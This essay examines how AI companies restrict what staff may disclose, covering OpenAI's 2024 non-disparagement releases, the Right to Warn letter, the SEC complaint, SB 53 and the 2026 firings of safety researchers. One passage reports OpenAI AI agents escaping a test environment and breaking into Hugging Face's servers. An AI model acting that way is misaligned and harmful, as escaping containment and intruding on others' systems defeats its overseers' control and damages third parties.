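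OpenAI had some reason to treat mutual agreements differently, because they bind the company as well. If it released the former employee and kept its own promise, only the company would be barred from disparagement. OpenAI could still have chosen to do that. Piper wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the exception for mutual agreements covered Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders. Jacob Hilton guessed that it applied to the original group who left to found Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. These few people knew more than almost anyone about how OpenAI was run. Sutskever's appearance at the Musk trial does not show that OpenAI had released him, because a private contract generally cannot stop a witness from giving truthful evidence in court.

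Everyone else received a release of some kind, but the wording varied. The blogger Zvi collected several versions in *OpenAI #8*. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email in which the company wrote that it "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". William Saunders, another former employee, quoted an email in which OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". OpenAI released Beth Barnes from those two provisions in her exit agreement and told her that it did not intend to enforce similar terms in other documents.

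Schlatter's version is firmer because OpenAI gave up its rights under the two provisions. But the rest of the agreement still applied, including the duty to keep its terms secret, so Schlatter had to ask permission before mentioning the release. Saunders' version covers the entire agreement, including the secrecy duty, but only describes what OpenAI intended in May 2024. That intention could change, particularly under new management or during a bitter dispute.

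Barnes also questioned whether any of the emails were legally binding. Her original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, and an email from OpenAI did not obviously meet that condition. Former staff had given nothing in return for the release, which might make it harder to enforce as a new contract.

These doubts are legitimate but probably modest. A company can usually waive a right that exists for its own benefit, and judges and arbitrators are reluctant to let one side punish the other for relying on a written assurance. OpenAI would also be trying to enforce an agreement that it had publicly apologised for and that may never have been valid. Barnes and Hilton both thought suing over reasonable criticism would be terrible for the company. The remaining risk falls mostly on people who cannot afford even a lawsuit they would expect to win. OpenAI could easily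 have removed this risk by sending each person a short amendment signed by both sides.

The post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* concluded that OpenAI had probably not sent the release emails to everyone. Of the 500 or more possible signatories in the post, only five had publicly reported a release when it appeared.

The count is weak evidence for that conclusion. There would be about five announcements if OpenAI had released 500 people and one in a hundred announced it, or if it had released only 250 and one in fifty did. Hilton said a released person might stay silent because they were worried about the remaining legal uncertainty, wanted time to decide what to say, were reluctant to join a public controversy, or had no wish to criticise a former employer.

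Piper had better evidence. She had spoken to about six former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. They had nothing obvious in common that would have let the company single them out. Many others later confirmed the releases to her. Everyone she knew of who had signed after 2019 had received the email, except people with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not reliably receive one, but in every case she knew of, they could get a release by writing to the company.

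OpenAI probably released nearly everyone it had promised to release, though people who left before 2019 may have had to ask. Former staff who talk to a journalist are not a random sample, and one sceptic in the discussion still found it strange that so few people in AI policy and testing had confirmed their release. But Piper had invited anyone OpenAI had left out to contact her anonymously.

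## How much AI company staff should be free to disclose

After May 2024, most former OpenAI staff could criticise the company again, but they still could not reveal what they had learned there. Beth Barnes thought this confidentiality obligation had silenced people more than the non-disparagement clause, and much of the later debate was about confidentiality.

Hardly anyone defends the threat to vested equity. People disagree more about what employees should be free to disclose, and to whom, when they believe an AI system is dangerous. Some want to protect staff who warn the public. Others would protect only reports to the government or inside the company. A third group puts more weight on secrecy, because some of what AI companies know would be dangerous to publish.

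### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo, Hilton and Saunders, but all four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Three of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

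1. Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. They would give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff take concerns about risks to the public as well as to those bodies, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against anyone who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

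The first request went further than OpenAI's recent promise about vested equity, because it would also bar a company from excluding a critic from a tender offer.

The fourth request was the contentious one. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it first, but until then they wanted staff to be free to go to the public. Their best argument was that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A company might break no law by releasing a model that its own safety team considered dangerous. An employee would then have no violation to report, and perhaps no agency with the power to act.

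Platformer criticised the signatories for offering few details of the recklessness they alleged. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and wanted the protection in place before somebody needed it. His answer is reasonable, but the letter provided little evidence of how often staff knew something important that they could not disclose.

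### Secrets that are dangerous to publish

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the letter was a serious mistake. He agreed that the field needed some kind of whistleblower protection but objected that the signatories' policy would in effect let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right. He warned that such disclosures could be "outright dangerous", even when well meant.

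If a researcher found that a released model gives real help with making a biological weapon, a detailed public warning would tell attackers which model to use and perhaps what to ask it. A description of weak security around a company's most capable model could likewise help someone steal it.

Achiam also argued that disclosure would damage trust. He said AI company staff had long been free to voice fears about AI catastrophe in public, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. If product teams came to expect leaks, he argued, they would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings, and the people best placed to notice a danger would hear less about it.

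Most confidential information would not help an attacker. The public could safely learn that a company had skipped a test or overruled its safety team. Companies write their own confidentiality rules and have an interest in making them cover embarrassing facts as well as hazardous ones. The signatories could have met much of Achiam's objection by excluding technical details that would help someone cause harm. In their fourth request, they accepted only that staff should avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily".

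Protecting only reports made to the government or within the company avoids most of this problem. An official can receive dangerous details without publishing them, demand documents to check the story, and in some cases order the company to stop. A mistaken employee also does much less damage this way. Governments need the information, too. Jennifer Gibson, quoted in The Signals Network's *OpenAI whistleblowers’ complaint to the SEC & our new Chief of Staff* (2024), argued that AI regulation was "doomed to fail" unless it protected the people inside these companies.

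These reports achieve nothing if the recipient ignores them or punishes the person who made them. Leopold Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI gave him an official warning for sharing a memo about its poor security with the board, and later told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

### The complaint to the SEC

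One attempt to use the government route began in June 2024, when one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investor protection law. Kohn said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) that his law firm had reviewed the company's agreements and judged them clear violations of federal law. The firm sent a follow-up letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July, and the letter became public through The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

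The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a). The rule forbids "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with the agency's staff about a possible violation of securities law, as Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep* explains. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects through their information. The rules apply to private companies as well as listed ones, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI whistleblowers file complaint with SEC on illegal NDAs*.

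A company can break the rule through the wording of a contract alone. In its first case of this kind, in 2015, the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR even though it knew of no employee the wording had stopped. OpenAI's main defence of the equity clause, that it never used the clause, would therefore help little here.

The whistleblowers made four allegations about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements:

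- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Staff had to give up their right to whistleblower payments.

The exit papers that Vox published only partly support these allegations. They required secrecy but let the signer give information to any state or federal agency, and they did not mention consent. They barred the signer from collecting money from OpenAI for giving that information, but arguably not from accepting SEC payments, which come from the agency. The allegations about consent and payments presumably rest on other contracts that the whistleblowers gave the SEC.

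The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI agreement containing a nondisclosure clause, make the company tell past and present staff about their right to report, and fine it for each improper agreement. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told The Washington Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected staff who made "protected disclosures", and that OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Her statement did not address the alleged consent requirement.

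Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time. He requested answers by 15 August. The question about permission was useful because the records would show whether OpenAI had ever used the alleged consent requirement.

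An OpenAI spokesperson replied publicly that in May the company had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees", according to the Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). This was a stronger commitment than OpenAI had given some former staff, who had been told only that it did not intend to enforce their agreements. It is also hard to reconcile with a letter that Jason Kwon sent to five other senators at about the same time. According to NDTV, Kwon pledged not to enforce the non-disparagement agreements except in specific cases. Those senators had also asked OpenAI to give up any power to punish critics by keeping them out of tender offers. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which did not address that request.

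No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements has become public, and even a successful case might now cost the company very little. The whistleblowers cited an $18 million penalty against J.P. Morgan in January 2024, but Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes a $148,000 penalty against the retailer Foot Locker under the same rule. The SEC took into account that Foot Locker had acted promptly to comply once the agency approached it, and OpenAI could cite its own changes in May 2024.

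The rule's protection is also limited to people who report possible breaches of securities law. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous has a case for the SEC only if there may have been such a breach, such as the company misleading investors about the danger. The complaint could have led OpenAI to correct its contracts without giving staff a place to report most safety concerns.

### Anthropic's agreements

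At least one other AI company also had secret non-disparagement agreements. At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he was confident from private information that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. He did not know of any threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public debate was similarly bad.

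Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied within days and largely confirmed it. He wrote that Anthropic had routinely included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. Anthropic had begun removing the terms on 1 June, he wrote, and people who had signed were free to say so. It would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns. Nanda, who had signed one of these agreements, asked whether Anthropic still intended to enforce the terms on other subjects. The company then released him from his agreement entirely.

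Anthropic treated its departing staff much better than OpenAI did. Severance is an additional payment, so a person who turned it down kept everything they had already earned, and the agreement would be easier to defend in court. The difference was smaller for outsiders, because they still could not tell what a former employee's silence meant.

### What whistleblower law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a California law written for AI staff, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It was still a proposal in late 2026 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

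| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or a security gap that could let foreigners steal the technology |
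| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with similar authority |
| The press, the public or a private safety group | No | No |

SB 53 grants part of what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. It protects warnings about dangers that break no other law, forbids contracts that would prevent those warnings, and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An engineer who thought a chatbot was harming teenagers' mental health would probably have to rely on older whistleblower law, which generally requires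 a suspected breach of some other rule. SB 53 also leaves out the many staff whose jobs don't involve managing these dangers, even if they discover one.

The federal bill would close several of these gaps. It covers more people and has no 50-casualty threshold, and employers could not use a contract or an arbitration clause to make staff waive its protection. Like SB 53, it would not protect people who disclose information to the public.

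### The dismissals of autumn 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company brought in METR, the nonprofit that Barnes runs, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

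OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October it wrote that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, wrote that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three and did not link it to METR or Hugging Face. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations.

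The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Their individual accounts differ a good deal:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
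- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that humans can follow a system's reasoning well enough to catch misbehaviour. He said that senior people at OpenAI knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

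They also denied leaking information for a September article about whether OpenAI's new Astra model was harder to monitor.

The two sides disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". OpenAI could support its account by publishing the rules it applied and the dates on which staff received them, without revealing the information at issue. Aschenbrenner's case in 2024 involved a similar dispute. OpenAI cited a document he had shared with outside researchers. He said he had removed the confidential parts and that colleagues did the same kind of thing all the time.

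Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, withheld judgement until more facts came out. He explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside their own company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to an outside safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one, but added that this did not make the firings right.

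Bullock's legal point seems correct, and SB 53 does not change it, because METR is not on its list of recipients. The whistleblower label also fits the researchers' own accounts awkwardly. Korbak said that OpenAI had asked him to talk to METR and then fired him for how he did it. Wang's account involves no disclosure to outsiders.

Even the Right to Warn principles would not settle the matter. METR looks like the kind of independent expert organisation the signatories had in mind, but their third request still protected trade secrets. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could well count as a trade secret. The signatories' fourth request covered only public disclosure of confidential information, and only if other processes had failed or no adequate process existed.

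OpenAI's reforms of May 2024 don't help here either, because they dealt with non-disparagement clauses, which restrict opinions, usually after a person has left. These dismissals concerned how current employees handled confidential information. The three criticised OpenAI in public about a week later. In 2024, Kokotajlo had expected to lose his vested equity for doing the same. That is a real improvement for people who leave, but staff who remain may conclude that their jobs are at risk. Wang warned that those who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

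### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators with access to a company's systems and staff could solve part of this problem. An employee could show a concern to someone who is allowed to see the evidence, understands it and whose career does not depend on the company. The evaluator could then publish a conclusion without revealing the dangerous details. This would also address Achiam's worry about trust, because the company would have agreed to the arrangement in advance.

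The first attempts were limited. According to Nolan, OpenAI gave METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, six days of access after the Hugging Face incident, and critics thought METR had received too little time and access. In September 2026, Altman publicly committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to back away from that commitment.

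Anthropic made a similar commitment that September. Nolan reported that the company would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices and assess its models.

Outsiders can learn more from access like this than from any open letter, but the companies still decide whom to admit and what to show them. An evaluator who publishes harsh findings might reasonably worry about not being invited back. Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who fear being fired for saying too much will probably say less.

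Companies could reduce that fear by setting out in writing what staff may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules in good faith. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. Lawmakers could go further by extending legal protection to reports made to approved evaluators. That would be a much smaller step than protecting disclosures to the public, since the evaluators would already have agreed to keep the company's secrets.
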